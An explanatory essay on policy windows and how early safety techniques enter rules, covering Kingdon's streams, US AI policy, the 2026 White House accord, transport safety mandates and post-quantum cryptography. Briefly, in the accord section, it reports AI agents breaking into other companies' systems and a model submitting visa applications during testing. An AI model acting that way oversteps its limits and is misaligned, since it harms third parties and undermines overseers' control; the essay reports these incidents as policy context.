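The framework of MacAskill and colleagues, which supplied the measures of persistence and contingency for the invented March test, also has a third factor. Significance is the average value per year of the time that an event adds. With *T* for the total duration and Δ*T* for the added time, as before, and Δ*V* for the added value,

Δ*V* = (Δ*V*/Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T*/*T*),

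or significance times persistence times contingency. The equation is true by definition. It is useful because the three factors can be easier to estimate separately.

In their worked example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2 and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9.

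Almost all of that value comes from the last period, and something similar may be true of AI safety. An ordinary speed-up adds months at the beginning of a technique's use, when AI models are least capable. An earlier arrival that changes which technique a law contains adds years of use later. Those years could be worth much more than the early months if the models become more dangerous over that time and the technique still works on them.

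Freitas-Groff's results give a rough idea of contingency for laws. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of laws that narrowly passed are in force, and just under 40% would have been even if they had lost. The vote therefore accounts for about half of their presence, a contingency of about 0.5. By comparison, contingency was 0.05 for the March test, which arrived only six months early in a ten-year life.

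How much a successful campaign matters depends partly on other campaigners. It matters less if supporters plan to keep proposing the measure until it passes. If nobody else would have proposed it, success raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, although that estimate relies on a fairly strong assumption about how repeated attempts work. Success also matters less for popular measures, because they tend to pass eventually. In one of Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passing a measure with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years.

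Multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give the wrong answer when the outcome is uncertain, as it always is with a speed-up. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of deciding which test a regulator adopts, in which case the test lasts 20 years, all of them due to the grant. Otherwise the test lasts 40 years and the grant makes no difference. The expected gain is 10% of 20 years, or two years. Average persistence is 38 years and average contingency is 0.1, so multiplying them gives 3.8 years, almost twice the right answer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining contingency under uncertainty as the change in expected duration divided by expected duration. Here that is 2/38, and multiplying it by 38 years gives the correct two years.

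The framework also evaluates each feature of the world separately and adds up the results, so if the March test replaces a questionnaire for ten years, the evaluator has to subtract the value the questionnaire would have had over those ten years.

### Applying the evidence to AI

A test for dangerous abilities may be useless within a few years, even if the law still requires it. In the framework's terms, the rule would persist but its significance would fall to zero. A state income tax, by contrast, can work in much the same way for a century. Freitas-Groff suggests that because policies last so long politically, their effects may depend more on whether technology makes them obsolete, and he mentions AI as something that could do so.

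Obsolescence greatly reduces the gains in the window calculation. If the technique and its rival both become useless five years after March, the expected gain falls from 1.4 years to about 0.45 with a worthless rival, and from 0.6 to about 0.26 with a rival that is 70% as good. Both gains are less than the six-month speed-up, because a rival can't keep a technique out for 20 years if the technique is useless after five. A permanent effect is therefore more plausible for something like a duty to test models, or a format for reporting the results, than for a particular set of questions.

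Freitas-Groff also found hints that policies persist less when there is more room to negotiate over them. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. Legislators can adjust many parts of an AI law, such as its deadlines, its exemptions and the size of company it covers, so missing a window might lead to a weaker rule a few years later instead of no rule. His smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums outside the United States otherwise look similar to the state referendums, but they don't include regulations and technical standards, where a specific testing method would usually appear.

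The evidence is thinnest for decisions inside companies. Freitas-Groff's best guess is that corporate policies are less persistent than laws, but he has no comparable estimates for them and says he is very uncertain. A frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework without a vote or a legislative timetable, so an early technique may be easier to add to, and to remove from, a framework than a law.

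## Policy windows and solutions that are ready in time

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why the US federal government takes up some subjects and neglects others that seem just as important. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon held 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. He spread them over four rounds so he could follow subjects as they gained and lost attention. He also added 23 case studies, including successes such as airline deregulation and failures such as national health insurance under President Carter.

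Kingdon concluded that specialists have often been promoting a solution for years before a problem comes along that it seems to fit, and that governments seldom notice a problem first and then look for a solution.

### Three streams

Kingdon's multiple streams framework treats policymaking as three parallel, mostly independent processes. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of unemployment: a country used to a rate of 10% pays little attention to it, but a rise from 6% to 10% is news. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups slowly develop, criticise and combine proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups, and what politicians take to be the public mood.

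A window opens when a change in one stream gives people a chance to bring all three together, but most windows close before anyone has used them. Some are predictable, such as those around annual budgets and elections. Others follow disasters, though not every disaster opens one. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises research by Thomas Birkland, who found that a disaster's effect depends on factors such as how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to campaign.

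Somebody usually has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may be politicians, lobbyists or researchers, and they put time into a favourite proposal and then present it as the answer to whatever problem has people's attention. Kingdon, writing about the federal government, compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that in smaller settings they can sometimes create the opportunity themselves. In one local case, one entrepreneur kept emergency planning on a municipality's agenda until it acted, though only about $100,000 of equipment was at stake. A committee drafting a technical annex is also a small setting, so one persistent researcher may have more influence there than in Congress.

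Solutions have to come first because attention can move on within weeks, while a workable proposal for a major change takes years. Once the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Officials also tend to avoid problems that they don't know how to solve, so an available solution can help a problem get attention in the first place. (The earlier window calculation assumed that windows open whether or not a technique is ready. If a finished technique makes them more frequent, and no rival is waiting, a six-month speed-up still gains six months on average, for the same reason as before.)

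Kingdon considered a finished idea ready only after specialists had circulated papers, held hearings, modified it and gradually got used to it, a process he called softening up. The hypothetical March test had only three months for this before the June rule. A real regulator might find in June that nobody outside the team had tried the test, and name the questionnaire in the rule anyway. The grant could then help only with a later rule, by starting the softening up six months sooner.

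### What a proposal needs besides being ready

Kingdon gave several criteria that affect which proposals survive:

- It must be technically feasible, meaning that it would work if someone carried it out.
- It must fit the values of the specialists in the field.
- Its expected cost must be tolerable.
- The public, or an important part of it, must be likely to accept it.
- Elected politicians must be reasonably likely to be receptive.

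Finishing early helps most with the first of these, because it leaves time for trials, and much less with the others. If the March test works well but requires developers to give a government laboratory full access to their unreleased models, the companies may fight it just as hard in June as they would have in December. If they object to the cost, the regulator may adopt a cheaper, shortened version, and the benefit of the grant then depends on how much that version can still detect.

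Proposals that look almost identical can fare differently because some are more feasible than others. Zahariadis studied privatisation in Britain, France and Germany, and found that the British government's unwillingness to invest in its nationalised industries affected them differently. One reason was that telecommunications was technically easier to sell off than the railways.

### Evidence for the framework

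Scholars have applied the framework far more often than they have tested it. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review by Michael Jones and colleagues, who found 311 meaningful applications from 2000 to 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But most references to Kingdon's work were superficial and barely discussed its main concepts. Paul Cairney and Michael Jones then reviewed what this literature had added to knowledge and found that some researchers had built detailed new models by redefining Kingdon's terms, which made their results hard to compare with his.

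A newer review, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, has a similar message. It found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts explicitly stated that they applied it. These counts show that people find the framework useful for describing events, but they are little evidence of whether it is true. The review also describes an effort by an international network of researchers to agree on hypotheses and test them systematically.

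Policy windows are especially hard to define. The political scientist Paul Sabatier complained that researchers tend to identify them after the event, as a convenient explanation for it. If a researcher infers an open window from a new law and a closed one from a failed proposal, no outcome can count against the theory. A better test would identify windows in advance, for example from election dates, and compare proposals that were ready with similar ones that were not. Freitas-Groff's comparison of close referendums is nearer to an experiment, but it starts once a proposal is on the ballot, so it can't show whether being ready helped to put it there.

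At least one case contradicts the feasibility criterion. In a study of China, Zhu found that proposals could succeed partly because they were technically infeasible. The bureaucracy couldn't handle them routinely, which drew the outside attention needed to change well-established rules.

### When no worked-out solution exists

In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) raise a more general objection. Officials facing a new phenomenon may have too little information, whereas Kingdon assumed they have too much, and too many ways of interpreting it. In the first weeks of COVID-19, for example, specialists could hardly judge which measures were feasible against a virus whose death rate nobody knew. Governments under pressure act anyway, using what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call "ad-hoc solutions". These are general measures that officials may borrow from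 another field or base on a simple rule, such as the precautionary principle of restricting something until there is evidence that it is safe. The European moratorium on genetically modified crops is one of their examples.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger acknowledge that their argument is mainly theoretical and still needs testing. But their examples show that a government can act without a worked-out proposal. A particular technique may still need to be ready to get into the rule, as the invented March test did.

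The value of a speed-up depends on how long a stopgap would last. Suppose legislators would fill every window with a stopgap half as good as the technique, and there is a 12% chance of a window in the gap. On the earlier formula, a six-month speed-up has an expected gain of 1.2 years if the stopgap would last 20 years, but only about two months if it would last three years. Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe ad hoc solutions as temporary, which suggests the smaller figure. But many of the referendum measures Freitas-Groff studied lasted because people had stopped paying attention, and the same could happen to a stopgap.

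They also expect unusual proposals to do better while knowledge is scarce. As evidence accumulates, interest groups attach it to positions they already hold, and small changes become more likely than bold ones. An early technique may therefore have an advantage even if no deadline falls within the time gained by developing it sooner.

### American AI policy before ChatGPT

US officials were writing about the ethics of AI well before most of the public had used it, but they had few specific proposals. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded the problems and solutions in more than 4,100 paragraphs from 63 strategic documents that the federal government had collected on its AI website, dated 2016 to 2020. Ethics came up in 57 of the documents but was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. About 53% of the proposed solutions fell into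 four familiar categories: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

Schiff draws two possible explanations from Kingdon's criteria, the first of which is technical feasibility. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on technical standards, reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics. But it was unclear how, or "whether there is yet sufficient scientific and technical basis" for doing so. The invented regulator without the March test is in much the same position.

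The second is fit with values. Hardly any of the documents called for changes to the social safety net or for redistributive taxes. Governments have known how to do both for generations, so a lack of ready methods can't explain why officials left them out.

Schiff treats these explanations as preliminary. He coded the documents by himself, and nearly all of them came from the executive branch. The results would also fit a third explanation he offers, that each agency interprets a broad ethical aim as a reason to do the kind of work it already does.

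### The window after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought AI much more political attention. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to manage its risks, including internal and external testing of models before release. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the Biden administration announced at the same time that it was developing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. The order followed in October. In July 2024, the White House (2024) reported that Apple had joined the 15 companies already committed, and that agencies had completed all the order's 270-day actions on schedule.

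In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that the policy window had been too small for what safety advocates tried to do. A Californian safety bill had failed. The EU had passed its AI Act, but Leicht doubted how far it would reach. The US executive order on AI was at risk from the incoming administration, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. AGORA now lists the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct.

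Leicht thinks part of the problem was that the policy window opened before most of the dangerous abilities existed. To justify immediate restrictions, advocates had to describe future harms vividly. Some decision-makers came away believing that AI would soon help people make biological weapons, and the advocates who had stressed this risk lost credibility when later evidence suggested that it was currently limited. The proposed rules were also unpopular because their burdens would have come immediately and their benefits later. Meanwhile, opponents of the California bill got to know one another and learned which arguments worked, so they would be better prepared next time.

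On this view, a ready proposal can do harm if its supporters use it too early. The land-preservation referendums described earlier suggest otherwise, since support often grew after a defeat. But those campaigns asked for much the same thing each time, and voters already understood it. Leicht also grants that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, without smaller incidents first, because advocates might then have no better window to wait for.

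Leicht's main success story is the founding of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. They required little political capital and built up expertise that officials could use when the next window opened. This suggests that if a window opens before the right technique is ready, policymakers can use it to set up the organisation that will develop the technique. In Leicht's view, the American institute was still vulnerable because its reach depended on the executive order.

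### The White House accord

Another policy window opened in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order that invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no power to block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic then reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and congressional elections were due on 3 November.

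On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, though *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead of SpaceX. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.

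Kingdon's three streams are hard to tell apart in this episode. AI developers reported the incidents that made up the problem, agreed to the solution, and took part in the politics. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who attended the White House meeting, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can act in all three streams at once.

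The accord had no deadlines at first. In October, an incident involving one of Anthropic's models led to the first action by the president's new AI task force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports a State Department spokesman's account that the model had submitted visa applications during testing. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The table shows these deadlines alongside earlier practice and the decisions that remain.

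| Deadline | Commitment | Earlier practice | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Safety staff at several developers | Which dangers the team monitors, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside testing under the 2023 pledges | What the auditor examines, how, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Safeguards in developers' own safety frameworks | Which controls to include |
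| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Developers' own safety frameworks | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | Audit committees for company accounts | What evidence the committee sees |

So the organisational parts were ready long before September. American listed companies also use internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to check their accounts, under rules that Congress strengthened in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. That doesn't prove that anyone copied the rules, but Hemesath and Wenzelburger would expect a government short of worked-out solutions to borrow a general method from another field.

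The technical details were not settled. The five commitments don't specify any test for an AI auditor to use or any result a model must achieve, whereas financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting standards. Stan points out that the commitments also set no deadline for the audits.

### Who fills the gap

For now, the companies will supply the missing content through their roadmaps and internal standards. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. These proposals are mostly about who would have authority over AI safety, and they do not specify how an auditor would establish that a model works as its designers intended.

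Signé describes Øvald's argument that a window for getting a subject onto the agenda produces a commitment instead of a finished proposal. Working out and adopting the policy is a second stage, with different people and more bargaining. A safety technique that wasn't ready on 29 September could therefore still be in time for the standards due on 31 January.

A new safety test would have to be nearly ready to get into the first standards. The companies had 28 days from the December meeting to hire auditors and announce roadmaps, and 59 days to put minimum standards in place. That is too little time to develop a demanding new test and persuade specialists to trust it, so the companies will probably rely on tests they already run. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that deadlines can reduce conflict during an unpredictable window, but that some issues drop out because policymakers don't feel ready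 to tackle them. If nobody has a good way to check for some danger by January, the first standards may omit that danger.

Each of the six companies will also make its own choice, unlike the invented regulator, who picks one test for everybody. Several of them might hire the same auditor, who brings the same methods to each, or they might end up with six sets of standards that outsiders can't easily compare.

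What the companies write in January is more likely to last if the White House makes the accord binding, because officials drafting a regulation would probably start from existing practice. The Biden administration similarly built on the 2023 pledges in an executive order about three months later, which lasted less than fifteen months.

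## Safety devices made compulsory after accidents

An accident can unexpectedly open a policy window, when regulators can require a device that engineers have already built or set a deadline for one that doesn't exist yet. Transport has the best-documented cases, because official investigators report on most major crashes. The table compares four American cases.

| Device | State before the accident | Accident | Rule or law | Deadline | Main alternative |
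|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning for aircraft | Working since about 1970 | TWA flight 514, December 1974 | December 1974 | 1975 | Radar alerts to controllers |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Prototypes in flight from the early 1980s | Cerritos, August 1986 | December 1987 | 1991, later 1993 | Systems that ignored existing transponders |
| Double hulls for oil tankers | In use, mostly on smaller ships | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | August 1990 | At once for new ships, 2015 for the last old ones | Mid-deck tanker |
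| Automatic train stopping | Working on a few lines | Chatsworth, September 2008 | October 2008 | 2015, later 2018 and 2020 | Older speed controls |

### Two warnings for pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft was working normally. A controller had cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend lower than was safe.

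The engineer Don Bateman had already spent several years developing a ground-proximity warning system, which measures an aircraft's height above the ground by radio and sounds an alarm if that height is shrinking too fast. By the end of the month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered large airliners to carry the device within a year.

A rule adopted this quickly must have had some preparation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had been recommending warnings of this kind since the early 1970s. What Kingdon called softening up was therefore largely complete before the crash, which probably only made the rule come sooner.

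Crashes of this type became much rarer among US airlines. During the same decade, the FAA also gave controllers a radar alert for aircraft flying too low, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cockpit device.

The early device detected only the ground directly below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of steep mountains ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a ridge near Cali, Colombia, about twelve seconds after its alarm began, and 159 people died. Bateman's team was already developing a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Airlines began fitting it within a couple of years, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory.

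A better device replaced the first one after about 25 years. The switch was fairly easy because an airline could fit the new version to a single aircraft and get the full benefit, whatever other airlines did. In Arthur's model, the bonus from each earlier adoption would be close to zero.

Collision avoidance depends much more on the equipment other aircraft carry. On 31 August 1986, an Aeromexico airliner and a small private Piper aircraft collided over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. In December 1987, Congress required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners with more than 30 seats. TCAS sends radio queries to other aircraft's transponders, the devices that answer air traffic radar. If another aircraft is on a collision course, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

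By the early 1970s, several manufacturers had built rival collision-avoidance systems in which aircraft exchanged dedicated signals, but these protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. TCAS could detect the many private aircraft that already had transponders, so its first users benefited immediately. These existing transponders helped TCAS more than being ready early did.

Even so, TCAS could not have told the Aeromexico crew to climb or descend, because it needs the other aircraft's altitude to do that and the Piper's transponder didn't report it. To fix this, the FAA separately required altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports.

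TCAS also doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Engineers had begun work on a successor, ACAS X, in the late 2000s. ACAS X has better decision rules, but it had to cooperate with TCAS because two aircraft on a collision course must agree which one climbs. The early choice of TCAS still constrains how aircraft communicate, although engineers can change how each device calculates its instructions.

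### The double hull becomes law

Putting a second layer of steel between a tanker's oil and the sea was a familiar idea long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. In May 1977, the U.S. Coast Guard (1977) proposed double bottoms for new tankers of more than 20,000 tons entering American waters. The next year, countries negotiating an international agreement settled for a weaker requirement that tankers place their seawater ballast tanks where they would shield some of the cargo.

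According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), designers and crews before 1990 had worked with double hulls mainly on tankers under 40,000 tons that carried refined products and similar cargoes. The Exxon Valdez could carry about five times as much. Double hulls were therefore already in use, but hardly anyone had tried them on large tankers carrying crude oil.

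The Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in March 1989. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required a double hull on any tanker ordered after 30 June of that year for use in American waters. Older tankers without double hulls had to leave those waters in stages, the last by 2015.

In early 1991, about half a year after the law, a National Research Council committee published a major comparison of 17 designs. The Oil & Gas Journal (1991) reported that the committee found none that was best in every kind of accident, but considered the double hull among the best for its cost. The committee's chairman, Henry Marcus, said a double hull would not have prevented the Exxon Valdez spill, because the impact would have punctured both layers. Like TCAS, the double hull was poorly suited to prevent the accident that made it compulsory, though it was a sensible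 precaution against future ones.

### A rival that uses the weight of the sea

The main rival was the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides but a single bottom. An oil-tight deck divides the cargo into an upper and a lower chamber. If a rock tears the bottom open, the pressure of the sea keeps most of the oil in.

Suppose a ship floats 20 metres deep and has an ordinary single-hull tank filled with 28 metres of oil. Oil weighs about 0.86 tonnes per cubic metre and seawater about 1.025. At the bottom of the tank, the oil presses down with 0.86 × 28, or about 24 tonnes per square metre, while the sea pushes up with 1.025 × 20, or 20.5. Oil runs out of a hole until the two are equal, which happens when

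oil height = 20.5/0.86 ≈ 23.8 metres.

The tank has then lost about 15% of its oil. If a deck halfway up limits the lower chamber to 14 metres of oil, the oil presses down with only about 12 tonnes per square metre. The sea then presses harder than the oil, so water flows in and the oil stays where it is.

The calculation leaves out the impact itself, when some oil can escape before the pressures balance. Maritime Reporter's *Mid-Deck Design In Doubt* (1992) describes model tests at a US Navy research centre that made a Coast Guard official doubt earlier assumptions about this initial loss. A double hull can prevent any loss if the rock pierces only the outer layer. The Coast Guard knew of two recent groundings in which this had happened.

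The United States took its double-hull requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, in November 1990. Other governments wanted to allow the mid-deck design as well. Two Coast Guard staff members wrote in MarineLink in May 1992 that the United States objected because an alternative should be proven before it is accepted, and they noted that no mid-deck tanker was in operation or under construction. An IMO study had found the two designs equivalent in total oil lost. Two New Jersey congressmen and 37 colleagues urged the Coast Guard to reject that conclusion.

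In March 1992 the IMO adopted a rule that accepted either the double hull or the mid-deck design. Knott (1993), in *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*, quotes the oil executive Bill Gray, who favoured the mid-deck and blamed "the 535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress" for the American position. But Congress had asked the Coast Guard to look for alternatives, and in December 1992 the Coast Guard reported finding no equivalent to the double hull for preventing spills from groundings.

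### Why nobody had built one

Five European shipyards adopted a German double-hull design as their standard and offered a French mid-deck tanker as an option, according to MarineLink's *HDW's Design For Double-Hull Tanker To Be European Standard*. The IMO had approved two alternative designs, the mid-deck and a Swedish variation on it accepted in 1997. By 2001, nobody had built a ship to either design, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001).

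Most tankers might need to visit an American port at some point. An owner who ordered a mid-deck ship could not send it to one, and would probably lose some of the resale value too. The Transportation Research Board concluded that the American rule had therefore "set the standard for the world", although the international rule was more permissive. The demand for proof further held back the mid-deck design, since nobody would pay for the first ship without knowing that American ports would admit it.

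The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) held that the agency could not accept an alternative to the double hull unless Congress amended the Act. The Transportation Research Board later read the same Act as letting the Coast Guard approve an equivalent design, but owners could not rely on that reading because the Coast Guard had not approved any.

A fair method for comparing other designs with the double hull also came late. Congress told the Coast Guard in 2004 to publish one, and a Department of Homeland Security notice (2005) announced it the following July. By then shipyards had been building double hulls for the American market for 15 years. Ships with double hulls already made up 39% of the world fleet by capacity in early 2001.

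### Did the better tanker lose?

The mid-deck tanker lost out, but it may not have been better than the double hull. That depends on how much worse a large spill is than a small one. The IMO compared designs using a weighted combination of the chance of no spill, the average spill and the extreme spill. According to the Transportation Research Board, the IMO chose the weights so that the double hull and the mid-deck would score equally. The Coast Guard gave most weight to the chance of no spill because it understood the Clean Water Act to prohibit any spill.

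The Transportation Research Board's committee tried to measure the harm directly by simulating 11,200 spills. It found that a spill of 50 million gallons, a hundred times larger than one of 500,000 gallons, affected the environment only about eight times as much. This favours the double hull, which often spills nothing, over a design that often spills a little. But the committee had tested its method only on single and double hulls, and it recommended that the Coast Guard apply it to the mid-deck next.

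The law also required double hulls before designers had suitable rules for building them. Guidelines written for single hulls allowed tanks that stretched the full width of a double-hull ship. The summary of the 1998 National Academies Press report estimates that ships with such tanks would spill about twice as much on average as double-hull ships with a wall running lengthwise through the cargo tanks. Four of the 19 double-hull designs the committee analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading. A legal limit on expected spills would have made designers deal with these differences.

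American waters had no tanker or barge spill above a million gallons between 1991 and 1995. The National Research Council credited this more to tougher inspections and owners' fear of large bills for spills than to the retirement of single-hull ships, since the first compulsory retirements came only in 1995. It estimated that replacing all single hulls with double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and two-thirds of the resulting oil loss.

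In accidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, a double hull reduced the average spill by an estimated 62% for tanker ships and 20% for barges. However, the *double hull tanker review* by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council in the region of the Exxon Valdez spill, warns that newer single-hull tankers with separate ballast tanks seemed to have spill rates similar to those of double-hull tankers, though the data were limited.

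The 1998 report estimated that an entirely double-hull world fleet would cost about $30 billion more over 20 years, or 10 cents per barrel of oil. So although the tanker case is good evidence that a law can shut out a later alternative, it is weak evidence that the world ended up with the wrong ship design. It may be only what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence.

### A deadline for a system that was not ready

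The train law, by contrast, required technology that railways could not yet install. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Five weeks after the crash, the Rail Safety Improvement Act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most toxic cargoes.

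Positive train control brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to. The Act listed the accidents the system must prevent, such as collisions between trains and derailments caused by speeding, but did not specify the technology. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, already had such a system on parts of its line between Washington and Boston. But American freight railways run trains on one another's tracks, and no existing system would work across all of them. The railways had to develop compatible radios and software, obtain radio frequencies and map their tracks.

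Most railways were not going to meet the deadline for installing positive train control. In 2015 several warned that they would stop running trains on the affected lines rather than break the law. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. The railways finished the installation in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track.

During those years, four passenger-train accidents of the kind that the system should prevent killed 17 people:

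- Four died when a commuter train derailed in New York in 2013.
- Eight died in an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015.
- Three died when an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, in 2017.
- Two died at Cayce, South Carolina, in 2018, where the signals were off because workers were installing train control.

All but the five deaths at DuPont and Cayce happened before the original deadline, while the law still gave the railways time to comply.

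An older speed control might have prevented the Philadelphia derailment without the new system. It already slowed southbound trains before the curve, but Amtrak hadn't set it up for northbound ones. Amtrak did so within days of the accident. Waiting for the complete system may have distracted people from this cheap partial one, or perhaps nobody had thought of the northbound risk.

In this case, finishing the technology sooner is worth only the months it saves. Congress had already decided that railways would use positive train control, so no rival technology could replace it while engineers finished it. If a grant had produced the compatible radios a year sooner, passengers would have gained about a year of protection. As for the law itself, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits.

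### The accidents that left no rule

People remember these four cases because each ended with a compulsory device. The list can't show how often having a finished device determined whether regulators required one, because it leaves out accidents after which no device was ready and accidents after which regulators ignored a device that was.

Collisions between aircraft offer a better comparison, since the same danger recurred while the technology improved. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. No working collision-avoidance device existed, and Congress paid for better air traffic control and created the agency that became the FAA. In 1978, another collision killed 144 people at San Diego. Engineers had experimental systems by then, and the FAA launched the TCAS programme in 1981. TCAS was nearly finished when the Cerritos collision happened, and this time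 Congress made the device compulsory.

One would expect that sequence if readiness matters. But it includes only three accidents over 30 years, and during that time flying became far more common and politicians may have become less tolerant of collisions.

The list can also mislead by including devices that regulators would have required anyway. If Bateman had finished the ground-proximity warning two years later, the FAA would probably have required the same device after a similar delay, because no rival device was competing with it.

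The tanker case is different because the timing may have decided whether the law allowed one design or two. Two more large spills hit Europe in the winter of 1992–93, from the Aegean Sea off Spain and the Braer off Shetland. If the Exxon Valdez had missed the reef and Congress had acted only after those spills, Congress would have known that the IMO had approved the mid-deck. Convincing tests of a mid-deck ship in early 1990 might also have persuaded Congress to allow equivalent designs more clearly. Nobody can know, and the members who opposed the mid-deck in 1992 might have opposed it anyway.

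### A remedy that was waiting for a warning

Some safety measures are ready before the harm they are meant to prevent. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements in 2016, and researchers around the world submitted candidates and tried to break one another's. NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

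The years of testing were useful. In 2022 researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE, two candidates that had survived several rounds, and they needed only an ordinary computer to break SIKE. If NIST had hurried to finish in 2021, it might have standardised Rainbow, then a finalist. An earlier standard would have been ready for more policy windows, but it might have been insecure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that both companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are unrelated to quantum computers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

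Three days earlier, the government had urged organisations to move faster to the new standards. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight companies that supported this, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Without finished standards, officials could only have told organisations to prepare, or to choose among candidates that might still fail. NIST finished its work just over two years before it was urgently needed, so a three-year delay would have left organisations without the standards when they needed them.

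More than two years after the standard was published, Anthropic and OpenAI still expected to finish moving their own systems to it "several years out". After the discoveries, they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Other organisations have to decide how quickly to act without being able to judge the weaknesses for themselves, because the companies are withholding their methods.

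A rapid move could also make the 2024 choices hard to reverse. Two of the three standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If someone found a serious weakness in this approach, organisations would have to replace systems they had only just installed. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for one of the two. It expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027, so companies that complete their move in the first half of that year will probably not have the backup.

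## How technical standards fix the methods known when they are drafted

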